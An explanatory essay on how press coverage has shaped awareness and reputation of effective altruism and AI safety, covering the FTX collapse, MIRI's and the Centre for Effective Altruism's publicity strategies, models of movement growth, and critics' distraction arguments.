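# Media coverage of effective altruism and AI safety, and its effect on public awareness and reputation

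## Effective altruism, AI safety and how the press came to cover them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Effective altruists have funded and done much of the work on AI safety, and newspapers and politicians now often treat the two as the same. They only partly overlap, but publicity about either can affect how people see the other.

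In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) traces the movement's ideas to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that people with money to spare owe much the same to those dying of hunger abroad. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. The careers service 80,000 Hours followed in 2011.

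Seventeen people voted on what to call an umbrella charity for the two Oxford groups, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. Nobody meant the charity to have a public presence, but the phrase caught on. The founders were already thinking about their image, though. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) quotes a 2011 email in which MacAskill complained that the current term, "do-gooder", "sucks". MacAskill later explained that the team was just starting to see the importance of good marketing.

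### What effective altruists pay for

The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists the principles behind its choices: some ways of helping do a hundred times more good than others, strangers matter as much as neighbours, people should change their minds when the evidence changes, and money spent on one cause can't be spent on another. Effective altruists compare problems by scale (how much harm is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Malaria nets do well on this test, and GiveWell estimates that they can save a child's life for about $5,500.

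*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimated that organisations working on these principles moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion the year before. Roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and dangerous AI, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. These shares are rough, because Moore, who works for Giving What We Can, used an AI model to help sort the money by cause. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) objected that "EA funders" can't be clearly separated from everyone else who supports the same charities.

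One foundation supplies most of the movement's money for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved about $1 billion in 2025 and put about half of that into such risks. On Moore's figures, that is something like $500 million of the movement's $600 million for them. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health "gets much more money than AI". That is right for the movement as a whole, but a reporter who looked only at its largest funder would see a roughly even split between catastrophic risks and all other causes.

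### How AI came in, and who works on it without being an effective altruist

The idea that strangers abroad count as much as neighbours extends easily to people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than other disasters because it would prevent all later generations from existing as well as killing the present one. The case for working on AI safety also rests on how few people do so. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment (the problem of ensuring that AI systems continue to further human values as they match or exceed human abilities), compared with hundreds of thousands or more who work to make AI more powerful.

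The EA Forum's history suggests that concern about AI was present early in the movement, alongside work on global poverty. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of members said they supported work on global poverty, and 54% picked at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk). Many early members came from, or overlapped with, the online "rationality" community around the blog LessWrong, which was already worried about AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought in more people in 2014, and Open Philanthropy began to fund the area at about the same time. Using surveys from 2015 to 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that only AI risk and animal welfare had risen steadily in priority.

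People need not accept longtermism or effective altruism to worry about AI, since anyone who expects human-level AI within a decade can worry for their own sake. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes AI safety as "becoming a separate movement", with its own training programmes and many recruits who joined out of concern about AI's risks, not because of EA. Much of the work is on computer chips, cybersecurity, export controls and how models fail, and many who do it would rather not use the label "AI safety". Olvera also thinks that those who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% are a loud minority. Olvera, who supports the movement, bases this on personal acquaintances and gives no count.

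Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that in September 2026 two heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also warned loudly about the technology they sell. Amodei's relationship to effective altruism is hard to classify. Moore writes that he took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student. eNCA reports that people consider him a key figure in EA's early days, that he now keeps a distance from the movement, and that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky. Journalists therefore have grounds for linking Anthropic to effective altruism, but those links don't show that everyone who fears AI is an effective altruist. The conservative Daily Caller's label for the movement, "The AI Doomsday Cartel", ignores that distinction.

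Another group studies the harm AI does now, for example through biased models, and usually calls its field AI ethics. Some of its members reject any association with effective altruism. Timnit Gebru, who founded a research institute in the field, told MIT Technology Review (*Inside effective altruism*, 2022) that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence.

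### The coverage before November 2022

The first stories to reach a wide audience were about young people with unusual career plans. In February 2013, WNYC's *Want to Give Back?* presented MacAskill's case for taking a job on Wall Street. He argued that half a high finance salary could pay for two charity workers, and that whoever took the job instead would be unlikely to give half the salary away. A few months later, the Washington Post published Matthews's *Join Wall Street. Save the World*, a profile of Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm so that he could donate his pay. The Japan Times' *Join Wall Street, save the world* (2013) brought the story to readers abroad. The profile was sympathetic, but it also drew criticism. One objection was that Trigg was turning a human life into a means. 80,000 Hours replied that hundreds of people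 would die of malaria if Trigg stopped donating.

The press continued to emphasize earning to give, as effective altruists call this strategy, long after the movement had retreated from it. The EA Forum's history dates the retreat to around 2015, when large donors had made money less scarce than people with the right skills. In late 2022, The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* still answered the question "What is effective altruism?" largely with the advice to get rich and donate.

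One reason the press covered effective altruism was that its most famous member, Sam Bankman-Fried, was earning money to give it away. MacAskill had met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and inspired him to seek a high-earning career. By 2021 Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which he had founded, and Fortune (2021) introduced him as "a practitioner of 'effective altruism'" who had so far given away $35 million. Fortune (2022) recalled how the media "loved to tell the story" of the billionaire's Toyota Corolla, and quoted a January 2022 video titled *The Most Generous Billionaire*. The magazine put Bankman-Fried on its cover in August 2022.

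After Bankman-Fried's fall, Vice's *Sam Bankman-Fried Was Supposed to Be Different. He Wasn't* dismissed the earlier favorable coverage of him as "a flurry of well-placed puff pieces". That is a little unfair to Fortune's cover story, *30-year-old billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried has been called the next Warren Buffett* (Roberts, 2022), which warned in its headline that it could all "end in disaster". But the headline was referring to a failed investment strategy, and readers would not have thought of fraud.

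Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, peaked in the same month, and effective altruists had planned for it. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill told fellow members that the launch should be a springboard for promoting longtermism, by getting "journalists and other influencers talking about the idea". The *What We Owe The Future EA April pre-order campaign* explained how members could help. Bestseller lists count pre-orders as first-week sales, so many pre-orders make a book more likely to be listed, which brings new buyers and more press invitations.

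The campaign seems to have worked, though nobody can say how much of the attention it produced. Hachette Book Group, the publisher, calls the book an instant New York Times bestseller on its page *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill's *Media* page lists a TIME cover story, a New Yorker profile and interviews with Ezra Klein and Tim Ferriss, all from August 2022. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on a wiki page entitled *What We Owe The Future*, named eight outlets that had featured the author or the book, and joked about MacAskill's success at public relations.

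Some of the writers were already sympathetic to effective altruism. In *Want to Do More Good?*, the TIME cover story, Bajekal (2022) disclosed having signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014 and giving about 15% of pre-tax income, mostly to charities that effective altruists recommend. Bajekal also raised critics' objections with MacAskill. The New Yorker's profile, *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), appeared under the question of whether MacAskill's followers had seen the threats clearly "or lost their way".

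There were also hostile pieces, mostly in smaller magazines. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's first book sceptically in 2015. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) mocked the movement's name as a claim to be better and smarter than everyone else, and in October 2022 MIT Technology Review called longtermism's concerns "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". On the left, *Against 'Effective Altruism'* complained that the movement had "mostly gotten a pass". These examples don't establish the average tone of coverage before FTX collapsed, since famous profiles are a poor sample of everything in print. But readers of big general magazines were likely to see effective altruism presented as the hobby of clever, generous people, and most of the criticism appeared elsewhere.

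### The turns since then

- **November 2022:** FTX went bankrupt, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.
- **March 2023:** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023:** AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
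- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, after which effective altruism looked to the public, in the words of The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, like "a force of palace intrigue".
- **September 2026:** Trump administration officials began to attack effective altruism by name, as they argued against regulating AI.
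- **October 2026:** The Economist gave the movement a cover, an editorial and a long report, according to Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, and the line beneath the headline of Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026) called it "admirable, but dangerous".
- **November 2026:** Netflix released *The Altruists*, a series about Bankman-Fried, which prompted explainers such as Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026).

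### What coverage can change, and in whom

People who argue about whether this publicity helped or hurt often mean different things by "helped" and "hurt". Suppose a town's newspaper starts writing about the local water company.

**Awareness** is whether people know that something exists. For example, awareness of a water company has risen if residents who had never thought about who supplied their water can now name the company.

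**Agenda-setting** is the influence of news on which issues people think are important. For example, after a month of front-page stories about water, residents who used to call parking their town's biggest problem might name water instead, even if the water is no worse than before.

**Framing** is the effect that the way a story is told has on how people understand the issue. If a newspaper covers a water leak by writing about old pipes, readers think the town should spend more on repairs, but if it writes about the directors' bonuses, they blame the leak on greed.

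**Liking or trust** is how people feel about those involved, such as whether residents believe the company the next time it says the water is safe to drink.

Public awareness and reputation can change separately, and in opposite directions. The Trigg profile made effective altruism better known while framing it as something for traders. Attacks on effective altruists as prophets of doom might damage their reputation while persuading more people that AI is worth worrying about. Forlini asked whether branding EA an enemy would neutralise the movement or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had".

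The effect of coverage also depends on who reads it. The general public votes and answers polls, but most people will at most form an opinion about effective altruism. Possible recruits and donors are a far smaller group, so coverage could double or halve the size of the movement without noticeably changing the results of national polls. The EA Forum's history cites a 2019 estimate of 4,700 to 10,000 people in the whole community, and Moore's generous count of donors for 2025 comes to about 86,000. Even if all of those donors lived in the United States, a poll of a thousand American adults would on average include fewer than one of them.

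A single person in this audience can matter a great deal. Olvera read a book about effective altruism and within months booked a flight from West Africa to California for the movement's 2017 conference. Bankman-Fried heard MacAskill's argument as a student, and ten years later his Future Fund committed more than $130 million in its first four months. Bajekal reported that the vast majority of the movement's new wealth at the time came from Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. For a fundraiser, a story that wins over one future billionaire is a success even if it bores most readers, though Bankman-Fried's example shows that such a success can do damage later.

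Political and business elites are also few, but they write laws, hire staff and run companies, and they may act on articles that hardly any voter reads. Their reaction may differ from the public's. Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with $11 million in support from a political committee that Bankman-Fried had funded. The movement's friends in technology and politics respected Flynn's concern with preventing pandemics and other disasters, but MIT Technology Review found that it struck many Oregonians as far-fetched, even in the middle of a pandemic. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and another suspected a Russian bot. Flynn lost the primary three months before TIME's interview with MacAskill became a cover story.

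## The dispute inside the movement over seeking publicity

Effective altruists have argued about whether to seek publicity for most of the movement's history. The Centre for Effective Altruism sought newspaper coverage in its early years, then decided that the mass media were a bad way to spread complicated ideas and turned to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. Since 2025 it has been hiring people to deal with journalists again. People who work on AI safety also disagree about whether to say in public that AI will probably kill everyone or to use milder language that officials will find easier to accept.

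### The case for bluntness

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, makes the fullest argument for publicity. For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. At the end of 2024, it said this research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that it now wanted to inform policymakers and the public instead.

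MIRI's goal is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It still wants people to build smarter-than-human systems one day, once they know how to do so safely. MIRI expects the usual political compromises to weaken any AI law until it is useless. It therefore thinks strong enough laws will pass only if policymakers themselves believe that building such systems would kill everyone, "including their children". Some policymakers can't judge the technical claims, so MIRI also wants to reach their advisers. It wants to reach the general public too, because elected politicians want to please voters and are more likely to regulate AI if more people call for it.

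Several people told MIRI's communications manager that this was naive, and that anyone who wants influence must "hoard status and credibility points". MIRI refused, replying that plenty of organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. It also thinks that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a mild warning will never persuade anyone to take drastic measures. MIRI accepts that officials may ignore it or stop inviting it for a while, but it hopes to earn a reputation for straight talk.

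The disagreement depends mostly on starting assumptions about the risk. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at, say, 5%, and thinks ordinary safety rules could halve it, will count a compromise law as a success and will not want to frighten off the officials who might write it. MIRI's claims about politicians are also in some tension with each other. If politicians pass adequate laws only once they understand the danger, then pressure from voters who are merely worried might produce the weak compromise that MIRI fears. MIRI answers that it helps to have strong measures under discussion, even if they are not universally popular.

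The claim that much of the public is already worried looks sound. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, cites another in which more than two thirds were concerned about the pace of AI development. But this helps the case for publicity less than it seems to, because another warning may add little if most people are already worried. MIRI lacks voters who want a particular law and will punish politicians who don't pass it.

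MIRI couldn't tell which channels worked best, so it tried many. It distinguished between "wave" content, such as talk shows and social media posts, which might introduce people to the subject, and "rock" content, such as websites and books, where they could then learn more. A short book for general readers was a high priority in 2024. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published one in 2025 under the unhedged title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* covered the debate over AI's dangers.

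Some effective altruists disliked the book. Olvera reports that MacAskill found its arguments disappointing, and makes the more damaging charge that some people who share its outlook express certainty of doom to spur others to act, though they believe the chance is below 50%. Olvera thinks they outnumber those who really do put the odds at 50% or more. MIRI has also made an accusation, that the diplomats hide how frightened they are. Both accusations rest on private conversations. An anonymous survey of staff at these organisations, compared with the organisations' public statements, would be much better evidence.

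### Who speaks if the movement doesn't

The Centre for Effective Altruism has a different reason for wanting publicity. Early in 2025 it complained that effective altruists had put too little effort into telling their own stories and had "let critics define us". It argued, roughly, that journalists will write about the movement whether or not its members talk to them, and that a good explanation can still shape most people's opinions because they know little or nothing about it. In its view, a better reputation would bring in recruits and donors and let members take jobs in government or business without hiding what they believe. The Centre also said that it would look at how people felt about the movement as well as how many had heard of it, and that it did not want growth regardless of the consequences.

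A year later, the Centre for Effective Altruism had little to show for this outside the movement. According to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*, it started 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed for seven and ended the year with three. Public feeling about effective altruism seemed to have stabilised, but the Centre took no credit for that. Meanwhile, participation in its programmes grew by 20–25% on almost the same spending, which it attributed to more events, a new careers course, better emails and revived student groups.

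The movement started growing again before anyone had run much of a press campaign, which slightly weakens the case for publicity. But good press might have made the growth faster, and people who sign up for a conference are a different audience from newspaper readers. One journalist who wanted to write that effective altruism wasn't dead had told Robinson, the Centre's head, that they lacked the data to support it. So growth may have to come before good coverage.

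For 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to pitch stories to journalists and to prepare for the Netflix series about Bankman-Fried. When the Trump administration began its attacks, Robinson told eNCA that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". By November the Centre was offering interviews in its *CEA press kit* and promising to try to answer every inquiry within 48 hours. Singer also defended effective altruism by name, but added that he was no "AI doomer". The movement has no leader who can speak for all of it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told eNCA that this was good, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

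Telling the story publicly can also reduce trust among people who already know it. After Bankman-Fried's conviction, Robinson wrote a Washington Post opinion piece headlined "After Bankman-Fried, effective altruists won't be fooled again". He described a period of reflection and reform, and cited a legal investigation that the charity had commissioned. In the comments under a Centre for Effective Altruism post about its media appearances, one member said the article read "like a puff piece". The member said that people at the Centre had never expected the investigation to help with reflection, and that it had even kept MacAskill from publishing his own account of what happened.

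Others defended Robinson. One pointed out that he had also listed new conflict-of-interest rules and a change of leadership, and that clearing the Centre's name mattered for its work. Another thought the investigation was a fairly costly way of showing that there was nothing to hide, but agreed that the article was "slightly disingenuous" and thought Robinson should probably do more media anyway. The most useful suggestion was that the charity could have published in advance a list of questions for the investigator to answer, so that readers could draw their own conclusions if an answer never appeared.

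### What gets lost on the way to the reader

The Centre for Effective Altruism's earlier retreat from the press rested on its "fidelity model". Its *Models of Community Building* explains that ideas should spread "with fidelity", so that they keep their nuance. The model judges ways of spreading effective altruism on four points: how many ideas they have room for, how much detail they allow, whether the audience is in a mood to reconsider, and whether the speaker can notice and correct misunderstandings. A political row on Twitter fails on all four, while conferences and long conversations with friends do well.

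Earning to give was the cautionary example. MacAskill's philosophy paper on the subject was 15 pages long, but far more people read headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world" and came away thinking that effective altruism means getting rich and donating. People who reject that idea may never properly consider effective altruism, and people who join because of it may be disappointed. If enough people join with only a loose understanding of the ideas, the ideas may be diluted until they hardly differ from what everyone already thought.

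*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner who has trained more than 500 activists, disputes how effective altruists use the model. People who promote charitable giving have also objected to it, on the grounds that some misunderstandings do little harm. A reader who learns from a newspaper only that some charities save far more lives than others has missed most of the philosophy, but may still give to a better charity. A garbled message about AI could do more damage. A politician who hears that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten everyone might conclude that their country should build it first.

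Another weakness of the model, more serious since 2022, is that it treats mass coverage as something the movement can decline. That was more or less true when the typical story was a friendly profile that needed someone's cooperation, but not after FTX collapsed, when reporters were going to write about effective altruism anyway. If the movement refuses interviews in those circumstances, it still gets low-fidelity coverage, and its critics are the ones explaining it to the public.

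Peter Hurford's idea of "weirdness points" is more about how speakers present themselves than which medium they use. Hurford argued that people take strange opinions less seriously, and that one strange opinion makes a person's other opinions sound strange too, so advocates should treat weirdness as a limited currency. Someone who asks friends to give away half their income, go vegan, support open borders and arrange to have their bodies frozen after death will meet a lot of resistance, but might have more success by choosing one of these and otherwise looking and sounding normal. Hurford also recommended pushing for tamer policies that are almost as good, and admitted that the evidence for these ideas was not very strong.

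The attacks of 2026 fit the theory. According to eNCA, a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", using one of the movement's oddest causes to discredit the rest. The Centre for Effective Altruism has been open about this cause, though, and in 2025 it advised the Shrimp Welfare Project on its appearance on *The Daily Show*.

Critics of the idea of weirdness points doubt that the supply of points is fixed. Yudkowsky earned some by writing a popular Harry Potter fan novel, and a vegan effective altruist may find it easier to interest other vegans in the movement's stranger ideas. The idea can also hurt people who can't help seeming odd. One effective altruist had taken comfort that the movement's goals had nothing to do with popularity, but after coming across weirdness points began to feel that each of their unusual habits was making the world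 worse.

AI risk is perhaps the best counterexample. Fifteen years ago it was about as weird as a cause could be, and a movement trying not to seem weird would have dropped it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an effective altruism conference in October 2026, told eNCA that he had at first found the subject "a little bit off-putting", but now thought that without those pioneers nobody would take it very seriously. However, people who were put off and left would not be at such a conference, and nobody has counted them.

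### When more attention makes a movement smaller

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gave the most precise argument for restraint. In its model, each person has a level of awareness, meaning how much they know about the movement, and a level of inclination, meaning how much they like it or would like it if they knew more. People high in both make up the movement. "Publicity", such as a stunt that newspapers report, mainly raises awareness. "Advocacy", such as a persuasive article, reaches fewer people but raises their inclination.

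Whether seeking publicity is the better approach depends on how the movement's growth ends. The movement might finish its job and need no more members ("saturation"), or nearly everyone might come to agree with it, as happened with taking lead out of consumer products ("acceptance"). In both cases publicity speeds up growth without changing the movement's final size, so seeking it is usually better. If everyone hears of the movement but only a minority supports it, as with abortion, the result is "controversy", and anything that puts people off can permanently shrink that minority. In a "collapse", people turn against the movement and it stops growing. Cotton-Barratt thought controversy was the most likely outcome for effective altruism.

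In an example with invented numbers, nobody in a town of 10,000 people has heard of a new movement. A careful word-of-mouth campaign would tell 1,000 new people a year, and 5% of them would join. A loud newspaper campaign would tell 2,000 new people a year, but only 4% would join because its tone would annoy some of them. Each person's decision to join or decline is permanent.

| End of year | Careful: have heard | Careful: members | Loud: have heard | Loud: members |
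|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 250 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 400 |

The loud campaign is ahead after one year and after five, but by then it has run out of people to tell. It stays at 400 members while the careful campaign grows to 500. In total work done by members over time, the careful campaign doesn't catch up until year 15. So if the movement exists to warn people that the town's dam will burst, and the dam will burst in year six, it should be loud. It should also be loud if word of mouth would never have reached more than, say, 7,000 people, because 5% of 7,000 is 350, which is fewer than the loud campaign's 400 members.

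Cotton-Barratt's own example makes the same point on a larger scale. A movement of 10,000 people is growing by 10 a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 recruits, a month's worth of growth, but put off 1% of everyone who might ever have joined. That 1% is 100 people at the movement's present size, fewer than the stunt recruits, but 10,000 at full size. Reaching full size a month early adds about 80,000 years of members' work (990,000 extra people for a twelfth of a year). Having 10,000 fewer members cancels out that gain within about eight years of the movement reaching full size, and after twenty years the stunt has lost the movement more than twice as much work as it added.

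Small changes in attitude can have a large effect on membership because only unusually sympathetic people join. If sympathy follows a bell curve in a population of a billion, and people join when they are at least 3.8 standard deviations more sympathetic than average, the movement has 72,000 members. If it becomes slightly more appealing, so that 3.7 standard deviations is enough, it gains another 35,000.

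All this assumes that the annoyance lasts. Cotton-Barratt thought that changes of opinion might fade, and so cut their estimated value to about a quarter. The adjusted estimates, which Cotton-Barratt warned were "basically pulled out of my head", were about $300,000 of useful work for a new recruit and about $150,000 for a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion. On these figures, if annoying someone does as much harm as pleasing them does good, an article that wins one recruit and annoys three other people is a net loss.

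The model gives AI safety groups reasons both to seek publicity and to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt says to favour awareness when work done soon is worth much more than work done later, and MIRI thinks that time is running out. But he also says to favour inclination when a cause needs political consensus, because a small group without opponents may shift policy more easily than a larger group with vocal opponents. MIRI, which wants laws soon, could accept the whole model and still seek publicity, while a group that expects decades of patient work on regulation could use it to justify avoiding publicity.

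The model also fits MIRI's aims badly in that it counts people who join, whereas MIRI needs people who will support a law. A voter can find MIRI insufferable and still want the government to stop companies from building dangerous machines. Cotton-Barratt also assumed that members do most of the recruiting, and noted that the argument changes if a new technology brings people in. Since ChatGPT's release, AI products have probably done more than any activist to make people think about AI.

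The Centre for Effective Altruism decided to concentrate on telling people who were already likely to be sympathetic, because it is harder to make people like the movement than to make them aware of it. This approach suits a movement that wants a few thousand capable recruits. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that large movements are hard to coordinate, so doubling the membership may produce much less than double the value. Neither point is much help to a campaign that needs millions of voters.

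### Keeping the two names apart

If a name puts people off, another option is to stop using it. Hurford once suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it at organizations such as 80,000 Hours, which has since made AI its main focus.

In October 2026, Olvera complained about how this has affected the movement's other work. The movement's money has paid for bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and GiveWell estimates that it has helped save about 340,000 lives. Effective altruists also funded the final trial of a malaria vaccine, helped ban pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves, and backed campaigns to build more housing before these were popular. Yet the movement is now known for saying that AI will kill us all, and Olvera objects that much of the movement isn't speaking up.

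This complaint is fair about the predictions of near-certain doom but less fair about the attention to AI, because the movement has chosen that emphasis itself. Even Robinson, who told eNCA that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety, agreed that AI safety "gets the most emphasis right now".

Some people on the AI side also want to separate from effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now just call themselves people working on AI safety. They are grateful to the movement for pointing them to the problem, but they want to build political alliances far too large for a "niche ideology". For example, a senator who opposes foreign aid might vote for AI testing, and has no reason to accept effective altruism's views on charity first.

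In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants separation because Williams thinks effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead. If Williams is right, a new name would not solve the problem, because the same people would still be in charge.

Others want to keep the connection. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, a member of staff at 80,000 Hours argues that organisations working on AI should keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and encouraging people to join the community. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, rejects the views that the movement is finished and that it should return to global health and animals. He wants it to help with the whole transition to a world with human-level AI, including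 neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and AI's powers of persuasion. This might well be the most useful thing the movement could do, but it would make the names "effective altruism" and "AI safety" even harder to separate. By Hurford's reckoning, promoting the welfare of AI systems would also use up much of the public's tolerance for unusual ideas. The Centre for Effective Altruism has decided against becoming an AI organisation and presents itself as the guardian of a set of principles.

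Distancing oneself from the movement can also look evasive. In March 2025, when Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism, she said that she was "not the expert" and that it seemed "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee of Anthropic, said that she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation. burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, objected that these remarks hid a close relationship. Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and had joined Anthropic that January. Other effective altruists agreed that the remarks could mislead even if literally true, because readers would imagine a company where one only occasionally meets an effective altruist. Defenders replied that Wired had already mentioned the company's early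 ties to the movement, and that the remarks only corrected the impression that Anthropic was an effective altruist company.

The defenders have a point that nobody has to call themselves an effective altruist, and plenty of people at AI companies never were one. But declining the label is different from playing down facts such as who funded an organisation or who is married to whom. Reporters can find those facts, and when they do, the earlier vagueness becomes part of the story. Someone who says "I don't use that term, but effective altruists paid for my first three years of work" gives reporters much less to expose.

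Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, says that the scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name. The Centre for Effective Altruism has responded by mocking the practice. An April Fools' post by one of its staff made fun of people who call themselves merely "EA-adjacent", and it became one of the most popular posts in the history of the movement's forum. The Centre reports that one reader, who had not wanted effective altruism on a résumé, felt embarrassed and applied for a job there. Robinson sees a collective action problem, because people benefit from the movement's good name without doing anything to maintain it. The temptation to leave that work to others is strongest when the movement's reputation is suffering, which is also when defending it would help most.

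### What would change their minds

MIRI promises to keep adjusting its strategy and asks supporters for stories of what happened when people heard its message, but it doesn't say what would make it give up on bluntness. Governments failing to shut down AI would not be enough, because MIRI could always reply that too few people had heard the warning. It should worry if public alarm kept rising for years and legislators still passed only weak laws, or if officials who had heard the blunt version became less willing to meet anyone who raised the subject. A strong law that diplomatic groups won quietly, without much public demand, would count against MIRI's theory more directly.

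The Centre for Effective Altruism should reconsider seeking publicity if more people heard of the movement but a smaller share of them liked it. It could also track newcomers by how they arrived. If those who came through a newspaper article left sooner and understood less than those who came through a friend, the fidelity model would have been right about the press. If they stayed as long and could explain the ideas as well, those who prefer restraint should concede that press coverage is not such a bad way to recruit. They should also change their minds if the movement gave no interviews for a year and hostile coverage continued at the same rate, since refusing interviews would not have reduced it.

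Cotton-Barratt listed the numbers that would make the model more reliable, including how many people already know about the movement, how quickly changes of opinion fade and how far they spread from one person to another. The last two matter most, because a loud campaign does little harm if the annoyance it causes fades within months and stays with the person who felt it, but a great deal if the annoyance lasts for years and spreads to friends.

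To test the value of separating the names of AI safety and effective altruism, researchers could show people the same AI proposal and tell a randomly chosen group that effective altruists support it. AI safety groups would have little reason to avoid the label if it made no difference, but if it reduced support, they would have a reason to build organisations with people and money from outside effective altruism. The experiment would also need a group that learns about the connection only after reading the proposal, because a politician who relied on a quiet separation would end up in that position.

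## The critics' view that coverage of AI risk distracts the public or is paid for

Effective altruists disagree about whether publicity works, but most of their critics assume that it does and object to the results. AI ethics researchers and writers on the left say that stories about extinction flatter AI companies and draw attention away from the harms AI does now. Investors and conservatives say that a small network of rich donors has paid to frighten the public. People often mix these complaints together, although the first group thinks the alarm helps AI companies and the second thinks it holds them back.

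### The distraction hypothesis

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the left's complaint with an analogy about drones. Aviation safety experts spent years studying realistic dangers, such as drones hitting passenger jets. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the money had gone instead to new graduates and drone bloggers worried about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into humans. The analogy assumes that AI is about as likely to kill everyone as dogs are to grow thumbs, but someone who put the chance at 5% would want to fund both groups.

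Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously too, but that extreme positions, hopeful or gloomy, get in the way of governing AI well. Timnit Gebru's 2022 essay for WIRED, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, went further and blamed effective altruism for a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'".

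The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction risk draws attention away from harms AI does now. If it is right, people who have just read about extinction risk should worry less about biased hiring software, for example, or support rules against it less, than similar people who read something else. The opposite could also happen, because a reader who learns that engineers can't fully control their AI systems might trust the hiring software less as well. Researchers have since run a survey experiment to test which happens.

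Talk of extinction could also distract newspapers, legislators or donors, even if it doesn't distract readers. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, eight about present harms and two about extinction. Then AI becomes big news, and the paper runs forty a month, sixteen about present harms and twenty-four about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 40%, but the number has doubled. To show that talk of extinction distracted the paper, critics would need to show that it would have run more than sixteen stories about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

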